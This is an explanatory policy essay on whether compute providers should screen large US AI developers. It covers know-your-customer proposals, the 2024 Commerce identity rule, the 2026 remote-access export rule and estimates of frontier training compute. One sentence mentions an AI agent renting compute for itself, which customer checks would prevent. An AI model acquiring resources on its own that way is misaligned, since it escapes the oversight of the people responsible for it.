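# Do Known American AI Developers Need Screening by Compute Providers?

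## What is compute-provider screening, and which companies are in question?

Compute-provider screening means that companies renting out large amounts of computing power would check the customers who use it to train AI models. The idea comes from banking, where banks have to know whose money they handle. In the United States, much of the interest in screening comes from export policy. Since October 2022 the government has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent time on the same chips over the internet. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would make cloud companies identify their foreign customers, partly to close that gap. Some researchers want providers to check large American customers too, which is odd because the biggest American users of computing power are well-known companies, and several of them own the machines.

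### Counting compute

"Compute" is short for "computing power". *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) defines it as the computational power and infrastructure needed to train and run AI models. Training is expensive but happens once. The developer feeds a model a huge body of data and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Running the finished model for users, called inference, costs far less per use but continues for as long as people use the model. Both happen in data centers on specialized chips called accelerators, and a big training run needs thousands of them working together. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that the compute used for training had grown by a factor of 55 million since 2010.

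The unit of account is the operation, one elementary step of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. The size of a training run is roughly

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × seconds × share of peak actually achieved.

A compute provider can calculate the maximum size of a customer's run from the bill, without looking at the customer's code or data. Suppose a customer uses 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, for 90 days. The bill would show 21.6 million chip-hours, or about 7.8 × 10^25 operations if every chip ran at peak speed the whole time. Chips don't do that in practice, and at 40 percent of peak the total would be about 3.1 × 10^25.

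This is why Egan and Heim want screening to be triggered by a total number of operations. Providers already bill by the chip-hour and can convert those hours to operations. Small customers would fall below the threshold and not be screened. Egan and Heim acknowledge that the government would have to keep adjusting the threshold as developers learn to do more with fewer operations, and that a customer could avoid screening by spreading work over several providers unless the providers share information.

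### Renting, and knowing the renter

Many developers don't build their own data centers. Under infrastructure as a service (IaaS), a provider rents out servers, storage and networks that it owns, and customers connect remotely to run their own software on them. IaaS is part of what most people call "the cloud", but other cloud services matter much less here. A chatbot, for example, is also a cloud service, but its users can't train a new large model with it.

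*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) defines a compute provider as a firm that makes computing resources available for developing and deploying AI, and excludes ready-made AI services. The provider is the legal entity that owns and operates the data centers, regardless of the number of buildings. The definition also covers companies that supply compute mostly to their own staff, so that none can escape a rule by labeling its usage "internal". That choice is contestable, and it matters a great deal for companies like Google and Meta. Egan and Heim were more tentative a year earlier, saying it "could be desirable" for large technology companies to keep records of their own usage and calling for more research.

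Know-your-customer (KYC) rules come from banking. They require a bank to identify its customers, judge how risky they are and report suspicious activity. In the version Egan and Heim propose for compute, a provider would gather information on customers above the threshold, run fraud detection, keep records, and report any customer that matches a high-risk profile set by the government. They add that requiring a real legal entity behind each account would also stop an AI agent from renting compute for itself.

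The Commerce proposal would require a customer identification program (CIP), a written procedure for establishing who the customer is. Heim and colleagues call it "essentially" a KYC program, which is fair as shorthand, but a provider can identify a customer without knowing what the customer does with the chips.

### Four jobs for a provider

Heim and colleagues identify four jobs a compute provider could do for a government: securing infrastructure, keeping records, verifying customers and enforcing rules. Airlines already do all four when they maintain security plans, keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding.

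Security means physically and digitally protecting whatever the customer keeps on the provider's machines, above all the model weights, since a thief who copies the weights has the model. Governments already impose similar duties on data centers that hold health records or defense data. A well-guarded building won't help much if the developer is careless with its own passwords, and Heim and colleagues treat the responsibility as shared between provider and developer. Security fits the list a little oddly, because the provider protects the customer and doesn't examine it.

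Record keeping means logging which customer used how much compute, and when. Providers already do most of this to bill customers and manage capacity. The logs help officials see where AI development is going, tie usage to real people and companies, and help investigators work out afterwards who did what. A provider could hold its records until a warrant arrives, or the law could also require it to report whenever a customer starts a very large training run. Companies that would accept one of these arrangements may well oppose the other.

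The simplest form of verification is an identity check. A provider could also classify a workload as training or inference and add up the operations it used, to check a developer's own declarations. Heim and colleagues think providers can probably do these things with data they already have, such as billing records and basic measurements of how the hardware is running. Providers can't answer finer questions, such as which data went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, unless they can see the customer's code and data. Hardware-based techniques called "confidential computing" might let a customer prove such a fact without revealing the rest, but Heim and colleagues treat this as future research. They made these judgments about feasibility in 2024, and they present their paper as a conceptual model, not a policy ready to implement.

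Enforcement means limiting or ending a customer's access. Egan and Heim point out that this is easier when chips are rented than when they are sold, because a provider can switch off a rented chip at any time, while an exporter can't recall a chip that has left the country.

"Screening" can therefore be used in a narrow sense, meaning only the identity check, which is one part of one job, or in a wide sense that covers all four jobs. People who say that screening Amazon would be silly usually have the narrow sense in mind, while people who say that a serious oversight system can't leave Amazon out usually have the wide one. Confirming that Meta is Meta is different from logging how many chip-hours Meta used last month, and a good argument against the first isn't an argument against the second. Any answer has to say which kind of screening it is about.

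### Who supplies whom

Whether a provider can screen a developer also depends on who owns the machines. In late 2026, American developers get their compute in four main ways, some of which involve no outside provider.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the clearest example of a developer that rents its compute. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, reports that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports that Anthropic owes Google a minimum of $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, even if it leaves the capacity unused. It has also agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with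 a SpaceX subsidiary, formerly called xAI, that develops the Grok models. All four suppliers build their own models.

This arrangement is the easy one to screen because it has a contract and a bill, with a separate company on each side. But no single supplier sees all of Anthropic's computing. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* describes software that Anthropic built to distribute its work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Anthropic also treats its compute as one pool for every purpose, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that at most 27 percent went to serving customers in the first half of 2026. A supplier that only added up Anthropic's chip-hours would be counting training and inference together.

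Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, outside partners will provide the land and power and run the data centers, while Anthropic leases the computing capacity. It isn't obvious whether the compute provider is then the landlord, the owner of the chips or Anthropic itself, at least under the definition that Heim and colleagues use.

Google designs accelerators called tensor processing units (TPUs), rents them to outsiders through Google Cloud, and uses them to train its own Gemini models. Amazon and Microsoft also run enormous clouds and have released their own models. When Google Cloud rents TPUs to Anthropic, it could check the customer's identity and log its usage. But when Google's own researchers train Gemini, Google is both the provider and the user, so a rule written for customers might not apply.

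Meta has long been the standard example of a developer that uses its own data centers, and Heim and colleagues cite it as one. In its third-quarter results, Meta (2026) said it expects capital expenditures of $135 billion to $145 billion for 2026 and described Muse Wonder as its "first frontier model". Unlike Google, Meta has no established cloud business, so it has no outside customers for compute and no routine for checking them.

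Meta does not appear to sell compute to outsiders yet, but that may change. In July, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg confirmed that Meta was exploring the sale of AI compute, as Dina reported in *Zuckerberg* (2026). Meta has since set up an enterprise unit, but the unit sells AI products such as agents and coding tools, and Engadget's *Meta is starting an enterprise business to justify its massive AI spending* notes that Meta had yet to announce specific plans for leasing out data-center capacity. In early December, the press still described compute sales as something Meta was exploring. If Meta starts selling compute, it will be in Google's position.

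Like other large companies, Meta now also rents extra computing capacity from much smaller ones. It has a contract worth up to $27 billion with Nebius, an AI infrastructure specialist, according to Infobae's *Meta negocia alquilar chips de IA de Google* (2026). Microsoft does the same, although it owns one of the world's largest clouds. It has a multiyear deal worth about $9.7 billion with IREN for capacity on Nvidia chips, according to UDN's *Google晶片版圖再下一城！Meta傳接近敲定數百億美元租約 包下TPU大單*, a Taiwanese news report.

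A larger deal may follow. Meta is close to renting about 375 megawatts of Google's TPUs from Crux AI, according to an Infobae article that relays a Bloomberg report based on anonymous sources. (The industry measures data centers by the electricity they draw.) Google and the investment firm Blackstone announced Crux AI in May 2026. The deal would take three quarters of the capacity the company plans to offer in 2027. Nobody has signed the contract, and the terms could change.

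If it goes through, a firm less than a year old would be checking Meta. The identity check would be quick, but enforcement is harder to imagine, because a provider that cut off a customer that large would lose most of its own business. SpaceX may already be in a milder version of this position. One unnamed customer accounted for 34.5 percent of its third-quarter revenue, and IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* cites a Bloomberg report, based on one person familiar with the matter, that the customer was Anthropic.

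Most of these companies fit more than one description. Meta trains on both its own machines and rented ones, and SpaceX owns chips, develops models and rents capacity to a competitor. A rule that applies to Meta's contract with Nebius may not cover a data center that Meta owns. It probably makes more sense to ask whether a given block of compute needs screening than whether a given company does.

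The companies in question are the known domestic developers, meaning US-headquartered companies publicly known to be training models near the frontier, chiefly Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Even if the main purpose of screening is to find foreign actors who hide their identity, screening these companies might still be useful for three reasons. An employee or team could misuse the company's compute. The company's security could be too weak to prevent theft of its models. Officials who want to compare developers may also need the same kind of usage records from all of them.

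## Why did the US rule leave American customers unverified?

The rule left American customers unverified mostly because it began as a measure against foreign hackers. The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal grew out of an emergency order about cyberattacks from abroad, and AI training became part of the design almost three years after that order. Commerce cited the order's scope to explain why providers wouldn't have to verify American customers. That explanation didn't address whether American customers are safe, so the omission is poor evidence about whether checking Google or Meta would do any good.

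### The threat was a rented server

On January 19, 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American IaaS providers to verify who their foreign customers are. In a letter to Congress, the White House (2021) explained that foreign actors were using American IaaS products in their cyberattacks. Robert O'Brien (2021), the national security adviser, called this a "longstanding, critical, security loophole".

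*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the proposal itself, gives a fuller account. It comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that also runs export controls. The proposal describes hackers abroad who rent a server from an American company and use it to steal trade secrets, spy, or threaten critical infrastructure. Providers normally require little more than an email address and a way to pay, so a hacker can drop one server and quickly rent another, and investigators have to start again.

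Resellers make it harder to identify who is using American cloud services. A foreign firm can open an account with an American cloud company and rent out the capacity, perhaps without tracking who its customers are. American investigators can serve a legal demand on the cloud company, but the company may know only the reseller.

The government therefore lacked the names of some customers, but not those of the known domestic developers. If an attack came from a server that Microsoft had rented, investigators would know whom to contact. They would be less sure with many obscure American customers, and an American criminal can rent a server under a false name as easily as a Russian one can. The order left those Americans out too, and the most likely explanation is legal.

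### Emergency powers point outward

*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Trump, 2021) relied mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). This law lets a president regulate or block transactions in which a foreign country or foreign national has some interest. The president must first declare an emergency over a threat that comes at least in substantial part from outside the United States. The 2021 order built on an emergency President Obama declared in April 2015 over cyberattacks.

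An order under that law requiring cloud providers to verify American customers would have been hard to defend. Congress could require such checks by ordinary statute, but Commerce was working from an executive order, and Section 1 of that order directed the department to address only foreign persons who obtain accounts. BIS gives that limit as its reason for restricting verification to foreigners.

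Trump also let Commerce, after an investigation, bar or restrict accounts for customers from a country where many people use American IaaS for attacks or resell it to attackers. The department could do the same to a particular foreign person with a record of either. These powers, too, could be used only against foreigners.

### AI training joins the design

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, added requirements for AI. Section 4.2(c) required Commerce to make American providers report any foreign person who does business with them to train a large AI model that could help in malicious cyber activity. The report had to include at least the foreign person's identity and the existence of the training run. Foreign resellers had to give the same information about their own customers, and a provider had to stop supplying any reseller that refused. Section 4.2(d) extended identity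 checks to the resellers' foreign customers.

The rule's AI provisions were also aimed at hacking. BIS proposed to cover models that could aid such things as social engineering (tricking people into giving up access), the discovery of software flaws or the spread of disinformation. A Chinese company training an ordinary commercial chatbot was a concern only if the chatbot could also do these things, although a capable general model usually can.

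A separate part of Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act to get reports directly from American developers. This division of labor makes sense because the government can compel Google to report what it is training, but it can't compel a company in Shenzhen to do so. It can compel the American company that rents servers to the Shenzhen company. Provider reports partly made up for the government's lack of the direct power over foreign developers that it already had over American ones.

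### What a provider would have had to do

Suppose an American start-up and a Singaporean one apply to the same American cloud company. Under the proposal, the cloud company must already have a customer identification program (CIP). Commerce set minimum requirements but gave providers considerable freedom over the contents, so a small hosting company's program could be quite different from Amazon's.

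Both start-ups supply the same basic data: name, address, payment method, source of funds, email addresses, telephone numbers, and the IP addresses from which they will use the account. Commerce considered requiring national identification numbers but dropped the idea as too burdensome. Both start-ups must also identify their beneficial owners, meaning individuals who have substantial control over the customer or at least a 25 percent stake in it.

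The provider then determines whether each start-up is a foreign customer, meaning any customer that isn't a "United States person". Once it has classed the American start-up and its owners as American, it can stop. For the Singaporean start-up, it must use documents or other evidence to form a reasonable belief about who the customer and its owners really are. The CIP must set out what the provider will do if verification fails, which could include refusing the account, monitoring it more closely in the meantime, or closing it later. It must also include a remedy for honest customers who fail the check by mistake.

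The beneficial-owner rule exists because a foreign actor can easily set up a Delaware company that is American on paper. If an American start-up has a foreign beneficial owner, the provider must verify that person. The same applies if an American account later gains a foreign owner, or if its holder resells all or part of it to a foreign person.

The process would involve little for a known developer. If Meta rented chips from an American provider, the provider would record Meta's details and look for people with substantial control over the company. The obvious one is Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most of the shareholder votes, and the check would end there because he is an American citizen. If Meta then resold some of the rented capacity to a company abroad, it would need its own customer identification program (CIP) to check that company, because Commerce proposed to treat American resellers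 as providers.

The requirement to report training runs would also cover only foreign customers. A provider would have to report once it had "knowledge" that it would do, or had done, business with a foreign person that could allow that person to train a model of the relevant kind. BIS defines knowledge broadly, to include being aware of a high probability or deliberately avoiding finding out. Commerce would set the technical conditions for a relevant model, which might include an amount of training compute, and update them as the field advanced. Under this rule, Amazon would not have to report Anthropic for training a model of any size on its chips, but it would have to report a French company for training one that met the conditions.

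### The case for verifying everyone

The rule's weak point is how providers separate foreign customers from American ones. They rely on information the customer enters, and the people Commerce most wanted to catch are willing to lie. A foreign hacker can avoid verification by giving an Ohio address and paying with an American card. His IP address might reveal that he is abroad, unless he connects through one of the US servers that such hackers already rent.

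Commerce knew about the difficulty and asked the public whether the basic data would let providers tell foreign customers from American ones, and what else they might need to collect. In September 2021, it had published an early notice asking how to carry out Trump's order, and received 21 comments. According to BIS's summary, commenters generally supported verifying all prospective customers, which would have avoided the problem. Some doubted that any version would work, because competent attackers would get around identity checks. Most asked the department to weigh the costs, which they expected to be substantial, and some wanted each provider to set its checks according to risk.

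Commerce adopted the idea of risk-based checks but limited verification to foreign customers. The commenters who wanted universal checks seem to have had the better argument about hackers, who would gain nothing by pretending to be American if everybody had to prove who they are. But that argument is about customers nobody has heard of. A hacker could invent an American identity or steal one, in principle even Microsoft's, so a provider does need to confirm that the person who opens an account in Microsoft's name works there. This takes one check at the start, and in a deal worth billions of dollars, the two companies' lawyers will have done it long before anybody plugs in a server.

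Universal verification would also burden people who don't develop AI, since every American with a small website on a rented server would have to produce documents and cloud companies would have to store them. Commerce was worried enough about storage to ask whether providers should have to delete data on accounts that only Americans own and use.

### Does training on your own machines count?

The proposal almost certainly didn't cover in-house compute. BIS took its definition of an IaaS product from the 2021 order, which describes a product or service "offered to a consumer" that provides processing, storage, networks or similar basic resources and lets the consumer run software of its choice. The definition includes free trials and whole physical machines reserved for one customer. BIS says it also includes offerings where a consumer contracts with a third party for access to hardware that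 the consumer doesn't manage.

Google researchers training Gemini on Google's TPUs partly fit this definition, because they run their own software on hardware that someone else maintains. But Google isn't offering them a product, they aren't consumers in any ordinary sense, and there is no third party. Even if an official treated the research team as a customer, it would be part of an American company, so verification would end once the team was sorted as American rather than foreign.

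A foreign subsidiary is harder to classify. Google's AI research arm, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London, and a British subsidiary is a separate legal person from its American parent. If the parent supplied it with compute under a contract and charged for it, a lawyer could describe that as a service offered to a foreign customer. Commerce proposed that a foreign subsidiary of an American cloud company wouldn't itself count as an American provider, but that addresses subsidiaries that sell compute, not those that use their parent's. The drafters probably didn't have the second kind in mind, since a hacker would struggle to pose as a division of Google.

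Meta's case is simpler. A company that offers no compute to anyone has no IaaS product and isn't an IaaS provider, so it wouldn't need a CIP. Heim and colleagues, by contrast, included internal supply in their definition of a compute provider because they were designing oversight of AI development, and a large training run matters wherever it happens. Commerce was trying to identify unknown users of American servers, and a company's own data center has none, or at least none that identity checks at sign-up would detect.

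The definition of IaaS also affects the mixed arrangements that developers now use. Commerce said that registering a domain name isn't IaaS, because the registrar supplies no processing, storage or network. By the same logic, a landlord who supplies only a building and electricity for a developer's own chips isn't an IaaS provider, but one who owns the chips and rents them out is. Under Anthropic Direct, whether the landlord is an IaaS provider would depend on who owns the hardware, which is an odd basis for overseeing a training run.

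### A way out for careful providers

Providers could request an exemption from the identity requirements by sending Commerce a written account of how they deter abuse of their services. They would be exempt if the Secretary of Commerce found that the program followed good security practice. The request could cover the whole provider, one type of account, one type of customer or a foreign reseller. Many commenters had hoped for published best practices that they could follow in place of the rule, while some had opposed any exemptions because they thought exemptions would defeat the purpose of the order.

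Amazon, Google and Microsoft would probably have obtained exemptions more easily than small hosting companies, because they have large teams that look for abuse on their clouds. If the biggest providers had been exempted, most foreign customers of American clouds might have avoided mandatory verification, along with the American ones. On the other hand, a good anti-abuse team watches what accounts do after they open, so it could catch a hacker who passed an identity check with forged papers.

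The exemption is also the only part of the design that took account of whether a customer was well known. Commerce could have exempted a type of customer, such as large listed companies from allied countries, if the provider had shown that it controlled abuse by other means. American companies needed no exemption because the rule already excluded them.

### What is left of the proposal

Comments on the proposal closed on April 29, 2024. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which contained the presidential instruction behind the reports on training runs. His own 2021 order stayed in force, and a 2025 White House message to Congress, *Taking Additional Steps With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, still listed that order among those that make up the cyber emergency. The identity checks therefore kept their legal basis,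 unlike the reports.

It is unclear whether Commerce still intends to finish the half of the rule on customer identity. Until it does, the 2024 text is best read as showing what the department thought it could ask of providers. The next rule on renting compute was an export-control rule and took a different approach.

### The 2026 remote-access rule

In mid-November 2026, BIS released an interim final rule on remote access to advanced chips (BIS, 2026). Interim final rules take effect before the public has commented on them, and this one took effect on November 19. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the text, which is unusual for an export-control rule. The rule's stated purpose was to stop companies from getting around the chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries.

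Chinese companies had been renting AI chips abroad for years, and their demand helped make countries such as Malaysia and Thailand some of the largest importers of those chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS had given the companies reason to think that renting was legal. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the bureau used to advise that export rules didn't cover providing computing capacity as a service, and that it had supported a bill that would have given it the power to regulate such services. It now claims it already has that power, apparently under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That reversal is an obvious basis for challenging the rule in court.

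The main control works through the chips. A company needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center abroad if it knows that the data center gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance". The restricted companies are those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. Total processing performance (TPP) is a score for a single chip:

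TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate steps per second (in trillions) × bit length of the numbers

The aggregate is the sum of all the chips' scores. Nvidia's H100 scores 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to pass the threshold. According to National Law Review, it takes 334 of the newer B200s.

These numbers are small by the standards of frontier AI. At 16 bits, 12 million TPP is about 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. Running at 40 percent of peak for 90 days would give roughly 2.3 × 10^24 operations, and a customer would need more than three years at that rate to match the 10,000-chip run in the earlier example. But BIS set the limit on cluster size, not total operations. A restricted company could use a cluster just below the limit indefinitely without anyone needing a license under this control, while using a much larger cluster for a single day would exceed the limit.

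The rule also leaves unclear whether an operator has to combine the access it gives to separate restricted customers, although it counts capacity across linked data centers (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing*, 2026).

### Who has to check whom

BIS expects the seller of the chips to find out how the data center checks its customers, and whether people from the restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of them. If the data center won't or can't answer, BIS presumes the seller knows the chips are going to a forbidden use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that where no license is necessary, the seller must still warn the recipient that it will need one if it later rents that much computing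 power to restricted companies.

The duty continues after delivery. If a data center in Thailand bought its chips lawfully and later signs up a large Chinese customer, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, even though no chip has moved. Data centers that were already supplying restricted companies at that scale when the rule came in have until February 17, 2027 to get a license.

The new rule is more intrusive than the 2024 proposal for an American customer of such a data center. Under the proposal, the customer's nationality was enough to settle the matter. Now the data center has to ask every customer, Americans included, about its ownership, though Meta can answer briefly. The customer's work for others also matters. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the explanatory text extends the restriction to customers from unrestricted countries that train models for a restricted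 company, take part in training them or merely provide models to it. There is at least one exception, for commercial recommender systems (software that suggests products or videos). According to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), this exception requires a report to BIS.

Suppose an American developer rents a large cluster in Malaysia and sells access to its models around the world. The data center operator can't rely on the developer's reputation alone. It may want to know whether any of the developer's customers are Chinese companies, and the chip seller may want evidence that the operator asked. So in a case like this, a provider now has a reason to question a known American developer about its foreign customers, even though the developer's identity isn't in doubt.

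National Law Review notes that the control doesn't cover computing power rented from an American data center, because chips inside the United States haven't been exported. A Chinese company can therefore rent 5,000 chips in Virginia without falling under the control, which would apply if it rented the same chips in Johor. The 2024 proposal would have filled part of this gap by requiring the Virginia provider to identify its customer, but only the control on data centers abroad is binding.

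### The exclusion for American companies

The best-known concession to American companies in the 2026 rule is part of a separate control. BIS now requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the final recipient or user is headquartered in the United States or has an ultimate parent there. It added the requirement because it saw an unacceptable risk that chips would be passed on to restricted buyers. If Microsoft builds a data center in Malaysia, Nvidia can send it chips without a license under this control.

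The exception requires a monthly report to BIS. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), whoever ships or transfers the chips must file it. The other controls also still apply. If Microsoft rented more than 12 million TPP from that Malaysian data center to Chinese companies, it would need a license like any other operator.

BIS has thus accepted American headquarters as a reason to skip the license, but still asked for a record. This is the closest current rules come to a policy on known American companies, and it treats checking customers and keeping records as separate questions. It is a weak precedent for screening developers, though, because the reports come from the seller, who knows what it delivered and to whom. A developer that trained a frontier model in the Malaysian data center would presumably appear in them as a buyer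 of chips, with no information about the training run.

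## Are the large developers really few, visible and domestic?

The large developers are few, but the group keeps changing, and Microsoft and Amazon have no model on the best public list of very large training runs. The companies are well known, but outsiders can only guess how much compute went into the models they released in 2026. All four are American by any ordinary legal test, though they have machines, staff and shareholders abroad. These complications don't make Google a suspicious customer, but they make it harder to write an exemption that covers the right companies and no others.

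### How many developers are there?

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, publishes the counts that most people use. Governments have used the same thresholds. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and an American export rule of January 2025, since repealed, set its threshold at 10^26, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI.

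In mid-2025, Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models, from only 12 developers, that it estimated were trained with 10^25 operations or more. OpenAI had eight, Google six and Anthropic five. Meta, xAI, Inflection (an American start-up), Mistral of France and Zhipu (now Z.ai) of China had two each. Nvidia, ByteDance, Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco had one each. Seven of the 12 developers were American, and they accounted for 26 of the models.

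Microsoft and Amazon had no models over the line, although Epoch had specifically searched Microsoft's releases. This evidence is now well over a year old, and Epoch couldn't rule out 22 more models, though it believed they were under the line. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also judges the in-house labs at Google and Meta much more advanced than those at Microsoft and Amazon. So the usual list of four combines two frontier developers, Google and Meta, with two companies that matter to frontier AI mainly because they rent out computers.

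The list has also grown quickly. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it was the only developer with a model on the list. Inflection and Google joined before the end of that year, and the other nine followed over the next year and a half. Alibaba probably belongs there too, since Epoch AI has a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^25 for its Qwen3-Max, from September 2025. Inflection stopped competing in March 2024, when Microsoft hired its chief executive and most of its staff. A list of known American developers made at the end of 2023 would therefore have included Inflection and might well have left out xAI.

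Very few publicly listed models exceed 10^26. Epoch AI's mid-2025 count put Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and, speculatively, Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, but its later table of models gives no figure for Claude Opus 4. The largest training run known to Epoch AI is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26. On these numbers, xAI is the only developer with good public evidence of a model above 10^26, and there is no such evidence for any of the four. It is hard to believe that Google, which owns more AI chips than anyone else, has trained nothing that large, and its absence probably reflects how little it publishes.

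Forecasts point to many more large models. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Both forecasts count models, not developers, and a developer can release many models, so the number of companies will grow more slowly.

A fixed threshold also misses capable models as training becomes more efficient. In April 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released V4 Pro, which was trained with an estimated 9.7 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's threshold. It scores 149.7 on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks. GPT-5 scores 150.0 and may have used almost seven times as much training compute.

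### Who owns the chips, and who uses them?

The four companies look much more like a small, exclusive group when measured by hardware. Epoch AI estimates that they are the world's four largest owners of AI compute, and that together with Oracle they held 71 percent of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. These shares are measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same peak speed as the chips being counted.

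Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) breaks Epoch's total down by company. Google has about 5 million H100-equivalents, Microsoft just under 3.5 million, Amazon 2.5 million, Meta 2.25 million and Oracle just over 1 million. The first four together own about 66 percent of the world's AI compute. Chinese companies own just over 5 percent, excluding smuggled chips and compute they rent abroad, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

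Owning chips is different from training models on them, though. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the five leading developers were using at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
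| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Google's AI lab therefore used less than a third of the compute Google owned. The rest went to cloud customers and to other Google products, such as search and ad selection. Going by the median estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic, which own almost none of their hardware, together used more than the Google and Meta labs did. Epoch AI estimates that all five labs combined probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

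Concentrated ownership is a reason to have cloud providers screen customers, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the three largest AI clouds and a rule covering them would reach most renters. It is a weaker reason to exempt those three companies from screening as developers. The small number of companies that train frontier models, which include OpenAI and Anthropic, is more relevant to that exemption.

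### What do outsiders know about the training?

The public knows very little about how much compute was used to train the newest American models, and less than it knows about some Chinese ones. In an August 2026 copy of Epoch AI's table, the training-compute column is blank for GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and Meta's Muse Spark. It has figures for two Chinese models of the same year, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download, so outsiders can at least measure their size.

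The older estimates aren't very solid either. Epoch AI rated nine of the 33 estimates on the mid-2025 list as high-precision, and noted that the developer had announced the figure for only one model, Inflection-2. Where developers published too little, Epoch estimated compute from test scores, based on how scores and compute were related in models whose compute was known. When it tested this method by withholding known figures, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by more than four for DeepSeek-V2. An error of 2.2 would be enough to put GPT-4.5, estimated at 6.4 × 10^25, above the 10^26 line. Epoch doesn't use the method for "reasoning" models, which spend extra compute working through a problem before they answer, and most leading models now do that.

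Total capacity is a bit easier to see. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical power of its compute, which rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch AI notes that no other frontier lab has disclosed this figure over time. Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing disclosed its very large supply contracts. Google and Meta are listed companies that own data centers and publish detailed accounts, but the accounts don't show how much compute their AI labs get. Their labs' compute can therefore be harder to estimate than that of a private company that rents, which is why the table's ranges for both are so wide.

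Exact compute figures for every released model would still miss the many experiments a lab runs before the final training run. At the three companies Epoch AI compared (OpenAI and two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai), final runs used less than half of research and development compute. A developer's total compute can also rise while its final runs shrink. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, but probably more in total once experiments are included, since the company's research compute budget was heading from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

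Developers also decide when the public hears about a model. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to its system card (the safety document published with a model), and announced it seven months later. For part of that time, Microsoft was running a version in its Bing search engine without saying so. Meta, by contrast, announced Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025 while still training it, then postponed the release. Epoch could include Behemoth in its count only because Meta had announced it. Epoch's table lists Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician, from May 2026, as "Unreleased", but outsiders can't easily tell whether it is built on a model that the public can use.

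The companies are visible, but their training runs mostly are not. That matters little if the purpose of screening is to identify the customer, since a provider can identify Google without knowing how much compute trained Gemini. It matters much more for the wider kinds of screening, where the provider's log would contain information the public doesn't already have.

### How American are they?

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have American headquarters and parent companies, and no foreign shareholder comes close to controlling any of them. But American hyperscalers (the companies with the largest data-center fleets) fairly often build AI data centers in other countries, according to Epoch AI. Epoch's ownership figures don't include chip locations, and its separate database of data-center locations covers only a minority of the world's AI compute, so neither shows how much of the four companies'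 two-thirds share is outside the United States.

The US government treats those foreign sites somewhat differently from domestic ones. An American company doesn't need the new license for chips going to Malaysia or Brazil, but monthly reports are still required. President Trump has also talked about restricting American companies' data centers abroad, though the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer cautions that it is unclear what policy might follow.

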